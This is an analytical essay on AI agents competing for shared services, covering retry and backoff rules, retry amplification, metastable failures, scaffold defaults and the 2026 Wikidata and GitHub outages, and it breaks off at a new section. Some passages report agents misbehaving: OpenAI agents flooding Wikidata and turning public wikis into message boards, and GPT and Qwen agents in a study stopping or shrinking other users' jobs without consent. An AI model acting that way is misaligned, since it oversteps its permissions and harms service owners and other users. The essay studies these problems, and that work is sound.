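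When a request arrives, the logistics company's service can answer it, queue it or refuse it. If requests arrive faster than the service can process them, queued requests wait longer. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running reliable services, gives the example of a server that needs 100 milliseconds per request and has a queue that holds ten times as many requests as the server can process at once. When the queue is full, each request takes 1.1 seconds. If the delay exceeds the caller's timeout, the caller gives up, and any work the server then does on that request is wasted. Codex's default timeout for calls to outside tools is 60 seconds.

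Agents can get around a rate limit by running more threads in parallel only if the limiter counts each thread separately. Tuman (2026) argues in *GitHub's Recent Crisis Has a Simple Fix* that agents may respond to a simple limit in this way, so a service should give each organisation its own queue. Tuman offers no data. Anthropic counts subagents' requests towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, so starting more subagents doesn't give a user more capacity.

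The service can also charge for each request, but this discourages only the use it charges for. If the wholesaler pays its model provider by the amount of text but looks up delivery records for free, it has a reason to limit subagents but little reason to limit lookups.

If a lookup fails, the scaffold may resend it without calling the model. Otherwise the scaffold passes the error to the model, which can wait, try something else or give up.

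### The rules for trying again

The simplest rule is a *fixed retry*, which resends the request at a fixed interval, up to a set number of times. This works well when failures are brief and unrelated to load. The Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because the caller uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success.

*Exponential backoff* doubles the wait after each failure, usually up to a maximum. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, waits 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 seconds between attempts when a model provider refuses a request for exceeding its limits. If the sixth attempt also fails, Strands reports an error after about two minutes of waiting in total.

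*Jitter* makes the wait random. Without it, 1,000 callers that fail at the same moment will all return at the same moment. The software kits that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supplies to its customers use the following rule, according to AWS's *Retry behavior*:

$$\text{wait}=U\times\min(20,\;b\cdot 2^{k})\ \text{seconds}.$$

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1, and k counts the retries from zero. The base b is 0.05 seconds for a temporary fault and 1 second when the service refuses a request because of a rate limit. Jitter resembles the private random numbers that Ezaki and colleagues gave their agents in the two-server task, but ordinary code applies the jitter, so it works even with a model that would not have used the number.

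A *token-bucket limiter* keeps a bucket that holds up to B tokens and gains R tokens a second. Each request uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the request waits or fails. In any period of t seconds, the limiter therefore admits at most B + Rt requests. With B = 50 and R = 10, an agent can send 50 requests in a burst and then 10 a second.

A *circuit breaker* stops calls to a service that seems to be failing. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) built one into a program that sits between agents and a model provider. If at least half of the last 20 requests failed, the breaker blocks all requests for ten seconds and then lets one test request through. If the test succeeds, traffic resumes; otherwise, the breaker blocks all requests again.

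### How retries multiply load

Suppose that each attempt fails with probability f and that the software allows r retries. The first attempt always happens. The second happens only if the first fails, which has probability f, and the third only if both fail, which has probability f². The expected number of attempts per request is therefore

$$1+f+f^2+\dots+f^r=\frac{1-f^{\,r+1}}{1-f}.$$

With three retries, this is 1.11 when 10% of attempts fail, 1.88 when half fail and 4 when all of them fail.

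On an overloaded service, f also depends on the retries themselves. Take a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,100 fresh ones, each with up to three immediate retries. At first 100 requests fail and come back, which raises the load to about 1,200. More attempts now fail, so more come back. The load L stops rising when the attempts that succeed exactly use up the capacity:

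$$L(1-f)=1{,}100\,(1-f^4)=1{,}000.$$

This gives f⁴ = 1/11, so f ≈ 0.55 and L ≈ 2,220. Demand 10% above capacity has produced a load of more than twice capacity.

The retries don't help the callers as a group, because the service completes 1,000 requests a second and leaves 100 unfinished with or without them. Each caller still has a reason to retry, because a caller that stopped while the others continued would fail more often.

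The number of retries allowed strongly affects the final load, even when the initial excess is small. The table uses the same method for a capacity of 1,000.

| Retries allowed | Load with 1,010 fresh requests | Load with 1,100 | Load with 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,110 | 1,430 | 2,370 |
| 3 | 1,460 | 2,220 | 4,160 |
| 10 | 2,920 | 5,110 | 10,520 |

These figures assume that fresh demand stays constant, that callers use every retry they have, and that a retry is as likely to fail as a first attempt. They also assume, optimistically, that refusing a request takes the service no work. If a refusal takes a tenth as much work as an answer, 1,100 fresh requests a second with up to three retries each produce a load of about 2,920 requests a second, of which the service completes only about 790. Without retries, it would complete 989.

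Waiting longer between retries doesn't necessarily reduce the load. In *What is Backoff For?*, Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, points out that backoff delays work without removing it. In Brooker's simulation of a long overload with a very large number of callers, backoff made almost no difference to the amplification. While one caller waits to retry, earlier retries from other callers arrive in its place. In the worked example, backoff would slow the climb to 2,220 but leave the final load unchanged.

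Backoff works when there are few callers and each finishes one request before starting the next, as an agent does when it looks up invoices one at a time. Each wait then also delays that caller's new requests. Waiting doesn't delay new requests when each incoming email starts a new agent, because emails keep arriving however long the existing agents wait. Subagents fall in between. They increase the number of simultaneous requests and also weaken backoff, because one subagent's wait doesn't delay the others.

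A better remedy for a long overload is to limit retries to a share of traffic. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, recommends a token bucket that applies only to retries, so that first attempts are always sent. AWS's bucket starts with 500 tokens. A retry uses 14 tokens after a temporary fault and 5 after a rate-limit refusal, and successful requests put tokens back. With AWS's default of three attempts, the bucket starts to empty once more than about 22% of attempts fail from faults, or 32% from refusals. The 55% failure rate in the worked example is well above both, so callers using this bucket would soon stop most retries. According to the copy of AWS's page that gives these numbers, customers still have to switch the new rules on.

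This protection is weaker for a large population of short-lived agents. Each bucket usually belongs to one running copy of the software, and Brooker found in simulation that spreading the same traffic over more callers left the buckets too full to block many retries. An agent whose tools start a new copy for every subagent gets a full bucket each time. With 500 tokens per bucket and 14 tokens deducted per retry, 1,000 new copies could make 35,000 failed retries before all their buckets ran out. Circuit breakers instead tripped too early in Brooker's simulation when there were many small callers, because each breaker relied on a small sample.

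Retries can also multiply across layers of software. Suppose a database's client library makes up to four attempts each time it is called, a tool calls the library up to four times, and the model calls the tool up to four times. One lookup can then produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts. Google gives the same figure for three layers of ordinary web software, and the Amazon Builders' Library describes five layers whose retries multiply the load on a database by 243.

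A request uses all 64 attempts only if the first 63 fail. If half of all attempts succeeded regardless of load, the inner layer would nearly always succeed by its fourth try, and the outer layers would add very few retries. But overload raises the failure rate. With 1,100 new requests, a capacity of 1,000 and up to 64 attempts per request, the load would settle near 27,000 attempts if the service kept running that long.

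### Overload that outlasts its cause

In the worked example, the overload ends soon after fresh demand falls below 1,000. Real services can stay overloaded for much longer. Engineers call this a metastable failure, in which a temporary disturbance pushes the system into a bad state that then sustains itself. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a simulation in which a server's queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load came down.

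The work of refusing requests is enough to cause this. Suppose a refusal takes half as much work as an answer, and a short surge has made every attempt fail. Fresh demand then returns to 900 requests a second, which the service handled easily before the surge. With three retries each, those 900 requests become 3,600 attempts, and refusing them all would take as much work as answering 1,800. The service can answer only 1,000 requests a second, so nothing succeeds and every caller keeps retrying. Fresh demand would have to fall below 500 a second before the service could recover.

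Crashes make recovery harder still. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy at any moment, demand may have to drop to about 1,000 before the rest can restart without crashing again.

Timeouts can have the same effect even if the server never refuses a request. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A caller that has had no answer after four steps sends the request again. If a surge leaves about 140 requests in the queue, the wait exceeds four steps and every new request arrives at least twice, so the server receives at least 60 requests per step. The queue keeps growing after the surge has ended, while the server spends much of its time answering duplicates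 of requests it has already served. The server recovers from a smaller surge that doesn't keep the wait above four steps for long enough.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the caller and the server each respond sensibly to a disturbance but make each other's problem worse. The caller resends because it hasn't received a reply, and the server works through its queue in order. In their model, exponential backoff prevents the failure. Having the server answer original requests before retries also prevents it, without the extra waiting that backoff adds.

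The second remedy could be hard to apply to agents. Code that retries a request usually sends an identical copy, which a server can recognise. A model that tries again may reword its search or use a different tool, so the retry looks like a new request to the server. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, deals with part of this problem. It calls for an agent's software to reuse the identifying key when it resends a request that changes data, which prevents a delayed retry from making the change twice. It also requires the software to back off if the server hasn't specified a waiting time.

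*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retry amplification was the most common sustaining effect and appeared in more than half of them. The study includes only failures that somebody investigated, so it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary overload becomes metastable.

All of these mechanisms can occur without a language model, and a bar game couldn't reveal them because each round starts with an empty bar. Someone forecasting whether agents could bring down a particular database would learn more from its spare capacity and the callers' timeouts and retry limits.

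### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

The default settings of common software are good evidence that the scaffold decides how hard an agent presses on a shared service. Anthropic publishes Claude Code's retry rules, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gives those for Codex. Researchers set similar limits in the scaffolds they build for experiments. The table includes scaffolds from *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates test environments for agents; *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), which tests agents on financial research; and *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), which has models negotiate with one another.

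| Scaffold or kit | What it retries | Retries allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most temporary failures in calls to the model | 10 |
| Codex | Requests to the model provider | 4 |
| Strands Agents | Rate-limit refusals by the model provider | 5 |
| AWS software kits | Faults and refusals by AWS services | 2 |
| *ClawEnvKit* | Refusals, server errors and timeouts in calls to the model | 5 |
| *Finance Agent Benchmark* | Rate-limit refusals | 8 |
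| *Talk is Cheap* | Rate-limit refusals by the model provider | 10 |

Most of the rows concern calls to the model itself. The model can't choose whether to retry a failed call, because that call would have produced its next decision. So when many agents compete for a model provider's servers, the scaffold and the operator determine almost everything about the retries.

*Talk is Cheap* illustrates how completely a scaffold can hide competition for a shared service. Its 950 negotiation games ran with a one-second pause between calls and up to ten retries with backoff. An agent failed to produce a valid decision after all its retries only 20 times. All 20 failures involved one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, and were caused by persistent rate limiting. The analysis excluded those rounds, which was reasonable for a study of negotiation. But the agents were sharing a limited resource throughout, and the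 results show almost no sign of it.

In April 2026, Agyemang and colleagues started 11 uncoordinated Claude Code agents at once on a single account. Three failed because of dropped connections or a server error, each after using about 45,000 tokens (word fragments). The researchers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures, but they don't report testing this. With only 11 agents, the result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 6% to 61%.

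They then ran larger tests on a mock server. With five agents there were no failures, but in the scenarios with ten or more, between 73% and 100% of the agents failed. Adding HiveMind, which queues and retries requests for all the agents together, reduced failures to between 0% and 18%. When the researchers removed one part of HiveMind at a time, removing retries did the most harm, and 7 of 11 agents failed. The results varied somewhat by chance, since two agents failed in one test of the complete system in this scenario and none failed in another.

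These retries helped because they all went through one program that limited how many requests were active at once. Agyemang and colleagues note that if ten agents retry separately after a refusal, their requests can arrive together and trigger the limit again. A shared program can therefore coordinate agents even if none of the models has any information about the others.

However, the mock tests can't show that the scaffold matters more than the model, because they didn't include a model. The agents were scripts that sent a fixed number of requests and stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from. Current versions of Claude Code retry many such errors, so the scripts' failure rates are a poor guide to theirs.

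The model has much more influence over calls to other services, such as the logistics company's database, because a scaffold often returns errors from those services to the model and lets it choose the next step. In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, the code retried rate-limit refusals by itself but passed other errors to the model. Conversations rarely grew too long for the model to handle, and when they did, it was usually because the model kept using the same tool without success. These repeated calls are also retries, but with no backoff and no limit except the length of the conversation.

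Developers may even encourage such persistence. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tests agents on tools that fail in realistic ways. In one task, a request for recent messages hits a temporary limit. To score highest, a model must try progressively smaller requests and tell the user if none works. This helps the user, and the extra requests here are small, but a model that learns to keep trying could also do so when a service is failing because of too much traffic.

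The dispute is easier to settle after splitting load into its parts. Let A be the number of agents running, s the number of workers that each agent splits into, q the number of new calls per second from each worker, and E the average number of attempts per call. The load is then

$$L=A\times s\times q\times E.$$

The operator controls A. The model usually sets q and often s, within the scaffold's limits. E depends on the retry rules and on how often attempts fail. Suppose 200 agents work alone and each makes a call every two seconds. The load is 100 requests a second. If every model splits its task among six subagents that work at the same pace, the load rises to 600. On a healthy service, the retry setting adds almost nothing because almost no attempts fail. If the service stops answering altogether and the scaffold allows three retries, the load rises to 2,400.

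Under normal conditions, the operator's and the model's choices probably matter more than the retry rules. During an overload, the retry rules can matter more and may determine whether the service recovers. Scaffolding matters more for retries of calls to the model and for many failures that outlast their cause, but the claim that it matters more in general is too broad. None of the measurements above tests that claim directly, since a direct test would require running several models in several scaffolds and counting the requests. A capable model may also respond to a refused request by looking for another way to get what it needs, which no retry setting controls.

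## What has contention among deployed agents looked like so far?

A good simulation of agents crowding a service should reproduce what happens when real agents do so. It can be checked against incidents at live services, but there have been few so far. Two outages in 2026, at the Wikidata Query Service in May and at the code-hosting site GitHub in August, have enough public detail to compare with the games. AI agents use both services, but nobody has published how much of the load came from them during either outage.

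### Crawlers before agents

Automated traffic strained public websites well before agents became common. A bulk crawler downloads pages at a pace its operator sets, usually to collect training data. An agent fetches pages when its current task requires them, so the load it puts on websites depends on how much work people give it.

Petrillo and Müller report in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that bandwidth use at the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, rose by 50% after January 2024. The Foundation blames bots. The OECD's *AI Training Overloads Put Online Infrastructure at Risk* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, lists higher costs and possible disruption among the consequences.

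The burden is mostly steady. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) explains that Wikipedia copes easily with short spikes, such as those during big news events, but that constant bot requests use up resources meant for volunteers and readers. A game that counts overloaded rounds would miss this kind of harm, because the service keeps running while its owner pays for the traffic.

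The line between crawlers and agents isn't sharp. An agent with a data-gathering task can download as many pages as a crawler, and some of the agents in the Wikidata case apparently did.

### The Wikidata Query Service, May 2026

Wikidata is the free database of facts behind Wikipedia. Anyone can use its query service to ask structured questions, such as which large cities have a female mayor. The service runs in two data centres, in Virginia and Texas.

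At 15:10 UTC on 7 May, scrapers, programs that extract data in bulk, started sending the service large numbers of queries. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing Wikimedia's postmortem, reports that at the peak half of all outside requests timed out and six servers were answering with data more than 20 hours old.

Wikimedia's engineers described the repair work in a public bug report, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026). The overloaded database had a safeguard that refused requests above a certain rate. This also blocked updates from Wikimedia's own software, so the data went stale. The growing delay triggered another safeguard, which throttled requests to Wikidata's main site. The Texas data centre wasn't affected.

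On Friday, the engineers took the Virginia servers out of use to let the servers catch up. When the delay started to grow again, they limited the clients sending the most aggressive queries. One engineer had a simple patch that would have exempted the updating software, but didn't want to deploy it just before a weekend.

The limits weren't enough, and the outage continued through Saturday and Sunday. The engineers had used a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects to choose whom to limit. On Monday they searched the query service's logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. After they blocked it, timeouts returned to normal. The outage ended at 13:50 UTC, nearly 95 hours after it began. According to Novaknown, the rate limits had also affected legitimate users, and Wikimedia later lifted the limits.

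The engineers didn't explain why the sample missed the scraper, but it could have done so if the scraper sent few requests. A program that sends one very slow query every ten seconds makes 8,640 requests a day, and a 1-in-128 sample would include about 68 of them. Those 68 would be hard to notice in a table covering every Wikimedia project. If the program spread its queries evenly over 1,000 network addresses, more than nine in ten of the addresses wouldn't appear in the day's sample.

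Five months later, on 5 October, the Foundation said it had found activity by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement. The agents made "millions of automated requests" to Wikimedia's programming interfaces, crawled millions of pages and sent "hundreds of thousands of data queries" to the query service. The Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to the May outage.

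The postmortem attributes the outage to "aggressive web scrapers" without naming a company, and Wikimedia hasn't said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper that the sample missed. Half a million queries would average about 1.5 a second if they all arrived during the outage, but one every 16 seconds if they were spread over three months. Even 1.5 a second could be harmless or could overload the service, depending on how long each query takes to answer.

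Reuters, in a report carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), went a little further and said the agents' visits and queries seemed to have triggered the disruption. OpenAI replied that it appreciated the findings and was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity.

The service was also in poor shape before May. It depends on Blazegraph, a database program that its developers abandoned in 2018, and scrapers had already taken it down completely in January. Bluerasberry (2026), in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges*, dates Wikidata's crisis to 2015 and regrets that the Wikidata community didn't discuss it sooner. Wikimedia therefore knew that capacity was short, but it couldn't have said exactly how much was left, because queries vary so much in the computing they need that no fixed number of them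 fills the service.

On Wikidata, bots that respect the site's delay signal have given way while programs that ignore it carried on. Wikidata slows down connections from the bots that respect the signal when its query service falls more than about ten minutes behind for a sustained period, as an engineer explains in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*. In spring 2026 a high delay lasted for days, and these bots' requests failed continually. The equivalent in the El Farol game would be cautious customers staying home while the bar remained full.

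There is no sign that the scrapers adjusted to one another. They could detect slow answers, timeouts and refusals, but not total demand. The engineers blocked the missed scraper by features its requests shared, which suggests common code and probably a single operator. A firm that starts 10,000 copies of one script has made one decision, so correlation between the copies isn't evidence of how independent agents reason. The recovery also doesn't prove that this scraper sent most of the traffic. Others were already under limits by Monday, so blocking a fairly small remaining source could have been enough to restore service.

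### GitHub, 17 August 2026

GitHub stores code for 225 million users, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*. Coding agents use both this storage and GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for users, such as testing new code.

At 13:40 UTC on Monday 17 August, traffic reached a new peak. A helper program that handled network traffic for one of GitHub's services reached its limit on simultaneous requests. More copies should have started automatically, but the scaling rule monitored only the main service. Requests backed up, and four of the machines that distribute traffic in one data centre ran out of network connections. GitHub's login checks passed through those machines, so the failure spread to issues, pull requests, Actions and the AI assistant Copilot.

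A bug in Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, then made the outage worse by repeatedly sending extra requests when one internal address replied late. Traffic to the service that issues Copilot's access tokens rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000, according to GitHub's write-up, which Hochstein (2026) quotes and discusses in *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series*. Hochstein points out that nobody can fix an outage by shipping a new version of a code editor. GitHub's engineers instead blocked the requests on their side, moved some traffic to another data centre and gradually let the blocked requests back in. The incident lasted more than seven and a half hours.

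Fedorov (2026), GitHub's chief technology officer, called the outage a capacity failure in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. Monthly commits (saved changes to code) had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April, or about 20% a month. At that rate, a component that can handle 30% more load reaches its limit in about six weeks, so an engineer who checked it in early July might have found nothing wrong.

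Alejandro Forero Cuervo, who had earlier written about overload protection at Google, rejects this explanation in a comment reproduced in *GitHub Outage* (Tsai, 2026). Forero Cuervo argues that some part of a large system will always be short of capacity, and that the real fault is that GitHub's system collapses when it should shed low-priority traffic and keep running. The figures give this view some support. Commits doubled in four months, but the editor bug increased traffic to one service tenfold within hours, which even an accurate forecast of demand alone would have missed.

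Fedorov doesn't attribute the growth to agents, but others do, and they are probably at least partly right. CyberInsider links the demand to AI coding tools and reports that GitHub had been preparing for a tenfold increase in capacity but later decided it needed a thirtyfold one. But extra commits can come from people who work faster with an agent's help, from newcomers who couldn't program before, or from agents that run unattended. Only unattended agents work through the night, so these three groups would load the service at different times of day.

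GitHub's August availability report (2026) gives a little evidence on this question.

| Start (UTC) | Duration | Trigger | Role of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August, 15:22 | 10 h 42 min | A routine software deployment briefly reduced capacity | Too little headroom |
| 17 August, 13:40 | 7 h 35 min | A new peak in traffic | Main trigger |
| 20 August, 14:43 | 9 h 54 min | A cloud provider's database failed | None reported |
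| 26 August, 15:11 | 2 h 50 min | A burst of events during a daily peak | Main trigger |
| 27 August, 10:04 | 2 h 8 min | The supplier of one AI model, Kimi K3, had a fault | None reported |

All three outages in which demand played a part began when offices were open in both western Europe and the eastern United States. This is consistent with load that still follows people's working hours. However, three cases are few, and one of the provider faults also began at that time of day.

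The Stack's *1 month, 5 outages* attributes all five GitHub outages to too many people and too many agents using strained infrastructure. GitHub's own explanations don't support that for the outages on 20 and 27 August. A count of outages due to agents based on the article would be five, but in GitHub's report load mattered in only three, and GitHub attributes none to agents.

The other months vary without any obvious trend. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counts eight incidents in July, and Oleksy's later reports count two in September and eight in October. Demand presumably didn't collapse in September and recover in October, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of pressure on the service.

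At least one of the October incidents started without a surge in demand. On 5 October, part of a cloud provider's network failed (Network Incidents, *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained*, 2026). The service that assigns GitHub Actions jobs made calls that got no reply, and these piled up until it ran out of memory. GitHub's jobs then shifted to a healthy region, which buckled too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's own machines failed to start within five minutes.

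### How the incidents differ from the game

The two main outages differ from El Farol on nearly every point that determines how the game turns out.

| | El Farol experiment | Wikidata, May 2026 | GitHub, 17 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could agents see others' demand? | Yes, as exact attendance figures | No, only delays and refusals | No, only delays and errors |
| Did they adapt? | They could stay away next round | Some editing bots slowed down; at least one scraper carried on | A client bug increased the load |
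| Was capacity known? | The prompt stated it | The owner knew it was short, but not by how much | GitHub's scaling rule overlooked the part that failed |
| Why might demand have moved together? | Same model, similar prompts | Shared code, probably a shared operator | Shared code and shared working hours |

The row on adaptation matters most for forecasting. In El Farol, a crowded night gives players a reason to stay at home, so demand tends to correct itself. On 17 August, delay produced more requests. Something similar had happened on 6 August, when the machines that run GitHub's jobs received jobs that GitHub had already cancelled and kept retrying them instead of taking on valid work. A game in which every refusal lowers the next round's demand predicts the wrong direction of change in demand for this type of failure.

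Adaptation sometimes helped, as on 27 August, when Copilot's "Auto" setting avoided a failing AI model by sending requests to others. But moving load elsewhere can also spread an overload. On 6 August, traffic shifted from one site to the others and pushed them past their limits. The result resembles Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, in which ten agents, all refused by one server, switched together to a smaller one. But GitHub's software, not the agents, moved the traffic, so replacing the models behind the agents wouldn't have changed where it went.

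Overload also took up a smaller share of the time in the incidents than in the game. GitHub's three demand-related outages in August lasted about 21 hours in total, or 2.8% of the month, and the Wikidata outage took up 12.7% of May. Mori and Johnson's figures for groups of four were above 50%. The game's capacity was half the number of players, whereas an owner normally buys enough to cover ordinary peaks, so the gap doesn't show that the game exaggerates the danger by a fixed factor. The comparison is also limited because each GitHub outage affected only some requests, and both months had outages notable enough to be written about.

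Comparing how overloaded hours cluster is more useful. Real services spend nearly all their time below capacity and then stay overloaded for hours or days. If each hour at GitHub were an independent round with a 2.8% chance of overload, the probability of seven overloaded hours in a row, starting at a given moment, would be about one in 74 billion. A simulation that scattered the overloaded hours at random could match the average perfectly and still be useless to an operator.

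The agents also had more options than the game's two moves, Go and Stay. For example, OpenAI has confirmed that some of its agents turned public wikis into message boards, as Satter reported for Reuters.

These incidents don't rule out correlated reasoning among deployed agents. Shared code, shared operators and the working day explain the surges at least as well, but a web server's log doesn't record why an agent sent a request, so two copies of a model that both decided to query Wikidata at noon would look the same in the log as two copies of a scheduled script.

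### Why the record is so poor

Wikimedia combined its own findings with research by three outside groups, METR, Transluce and Ruby Hack, to work out who sent the traffic, but it could still only say who it believed the operator was. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, complained of "the difficulty and effort involved" in attributing the traffic. Agents that present themselves as ordinary browsers make this harder. The Foundation has asked AI companies to make their systems easy for site owners to identify (Greig 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

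Even with the raw logs, engineers may have to guess. During an earlier overload of the query service, in November 2025, their usual tools showed no obviously abusive traffic. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) says they searched the logs by hand and banned a client that had a generic name and seemed to send only malformed queries. By then the load had passed, so they couldn't tell whether the ban had helped.

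Public reports also cover only certain kinds of events. CyberInsider says that GitHub reported 26 incidents in July 2026, but GitHub's monthly report for July describes only eight. The monthly reports probably have a higher threshold for inclusion, which would leave out the small overloads that are most useful for modeling crowding.

Prevented overloads leave even less public evidence. In August, GitHub's improved protection for Git, the system that stores the code, handled 6.4% more traffic while cutting the longest delays by 78%. If a service absorbs 990 surges and fails in ten, the public can read only about the ten failures. A researcher who fitted a simulation to those ten would conclude that a surge always brings the service down.

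Sometimes the owner can't see the danger either. *Addressing GitHub's recent availability issues* explains that the load behind an outage earlier in 2026 had been visible only when GitHub released new AI models or usage policies. The rest of the time, stored copies of the data hid it. Some fields had grown from a few bytes per user to kilobytes, and no one had noticed how dangerous this was.

Commercial secrecy accounts for much of the remaining gap. GitHub publishes its total number of commits but not the share made by agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has 50 petabytes of records to search for unintended activity by its agents, and says the review costs more than $500,000 a day. By 26 September it had notified over 100 organisations. Novaknown reports that one reason for a notice is that an agent impaired a service's availability, so OpenAI has presumably found some cases of overload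 that outsiders don't know about.

What outsiders learn about deployed agents can depend on luck. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which came to light because the university's web statistics were public. The same statistics exposed one user's access key and the agents' queries about FBI crime data, so companies could leak similar information if they published their logs without redacting them.

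### Logs that could test a simulation

A usable validation set needs records from both the service that receives a request and the agent that sends it. The service's operator knows what arrived and how many resources the service used to answer it. Only the agent's operator, or the company that runs its scaffold, knows which task the request served and what the agent did after a refusal.

| Record | Who holds it | What it would help to test |
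|---|---|---|
| Time, processing cost and outcome of each request | The service | Whether simulated load has the right size and lasts the right time |
| Working capacity and rate limits at each moment | The service | Whether demand rose or capacity fell |
| A coded identity for each operator and agent | The operator and the service | Whether a surge came from many independent agents or one firm |
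| Versions of the model, scaffold and prompt | The operator and the scaffold's developer | Whether agents moved together because of reasoning or code |
| Task number, and a link from each retry to the original request | The scaffold | How much of the load was new work |
| The error an agent received and its next action | The scaffold | Whether agents back off, persist or go elsewhere |

The set would have to include quiet weeks as well as outages, so that researchers could see how often similar demand causes no trouble. They could then fit a simulation to some of the weeks and check its forecasts against the others.

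Sampling the logs can also remove almost every record of how an agent reacts to being refused. If a service keeps a random one in 128 requests, as Wikimedia did for the table its engineers first used, the chance that the sample contains both a given refused request and the same agent's next request is one in 128², or one in 16,384.

Keeping *all* the requests from one in 128 clients would preserve those sequences. It would also miss any given large scraper 127 times out of 128, so the service should keep complete records for the clients that use the most processing time as well. Processing time is a better criterion than the number of queries because a client with a few slow queries can do more damage than one with many quick ones.

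With records like these, researchers could start to separate the possible causes of correlation. They would first remove the daily and weekly pattern, since two agents whose users both start work at nine will look correlated even if they share nothing else. Then they could compare pairs of agents. If agents with the same model still surged together when their scaffolds, operators and tasks differed, shared reasoning would be a serious explanation. If only agents with the same scaffold surged together, the cause would more likely be the scaffold's code. The comparison would need many operators, because researchers can't separate the effects of model and scaffold within a firm that uses only one of each.

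A first set could be small. Wikimedia has the query service's logs from 7 to 11 May, and OpenAI may have records of what its agents requested in those four days. Matching the two by time and query would show what share of the load came from OpenAI's agents, whether the missed scraper was among them, and what the agents did when their queries timed out.

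## What do tests with real shared resources add?

Live incidents leave patchy logs, but researchers who build their own shared service can record everything that happens on it. In such a testbed, agents use real resources, such as a server, a quota or a budget, under controlled conditions. Testbeds can come closer to live deployment than text games do by including real tools, delays and errors, shortages, money and outside users, but most include only some of these.

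No published study seems to have run the same agents in a text game and then on a real service. For now, researchers can only compare live results with results from the most similar text games, which usually involved different models and a different task.

### Simulated tools

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave agents working tools but simulated the resources behind them. Their 77 scenarios involve a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for merging code. They compared a single agent acting for every user (a coordinator) with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

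In the budget scenarios, 4 to 16 agents submitted overnight jobs for different researchers. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. Code simulated both the budget and the clock, so the scarcity was not real. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, teams whose agents could message one another achieved 30%, and teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%.

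Larger teams scored lower, and their lower scores were most closely associated with spending on unfinished jobs. This wasted spending partly fits El Farol experiments, which would lead one to expect too many agents rushing for the budget. But as teams that could communicate grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of active agents went from about three to two for Sonnet and from about three to four for Sol. A forecast that multiplied one agent's demand by the size of the team would have been far too high.

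Agents could also cause trouble in ways that a choice between Go and Stay doesn't allow. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

The group orders went wrong partly because of timing. One user had a special request, and in 94–99% of completed runs somebody sent it to the agent that placed the order. But the request had reached that agent's input by the time it ordered in only 47–67% of those runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, the order met the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the rule. A game played in rounds avoids this failure because its script gives every player the latest results before anyone chooses.

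Long-running agent worlds are also simulated. *In an AI Simulation Cage Match, Can There Be a Winner?* (Maravegias, 2026) describes five virtual worlds that the company Emergence built, each with ten agents. The worlds differed only in the models behind the agents, and they diverged within a day. Studies using text games had also found large differences between models. But Emergence ran only one world per set of models, so some of the divergence could be due to chance.

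### Real network calls and real computing load

In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents run as separate programs and contact a market server over a network, as they would on a commercial site. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers, businesses and payments are all invented, and the experiments study how agents choose a good supplier, not how they compete for a scarce one.

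The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. El Farol can't predict this effect because all its players move at once. If agents chose between servers this way, they might crowd onto whichever replied fastest until it slowed down, but the experiment did not test this.

A cheaper method measures the load without letting agents respond to it. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) recorded what models wrote during single runs, then executed the same tool calls with many runs overlapping, so that they competed for real processors, disk and memory. At higher request rates, memory use grew by 5.8 times on average for web search and 1.6 times for coding. However, a recorded agent cannot give up, wait or try something else when its tools slow down. Text games do measure agents' behaviour, but not under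 real load.

### Resources that really run out

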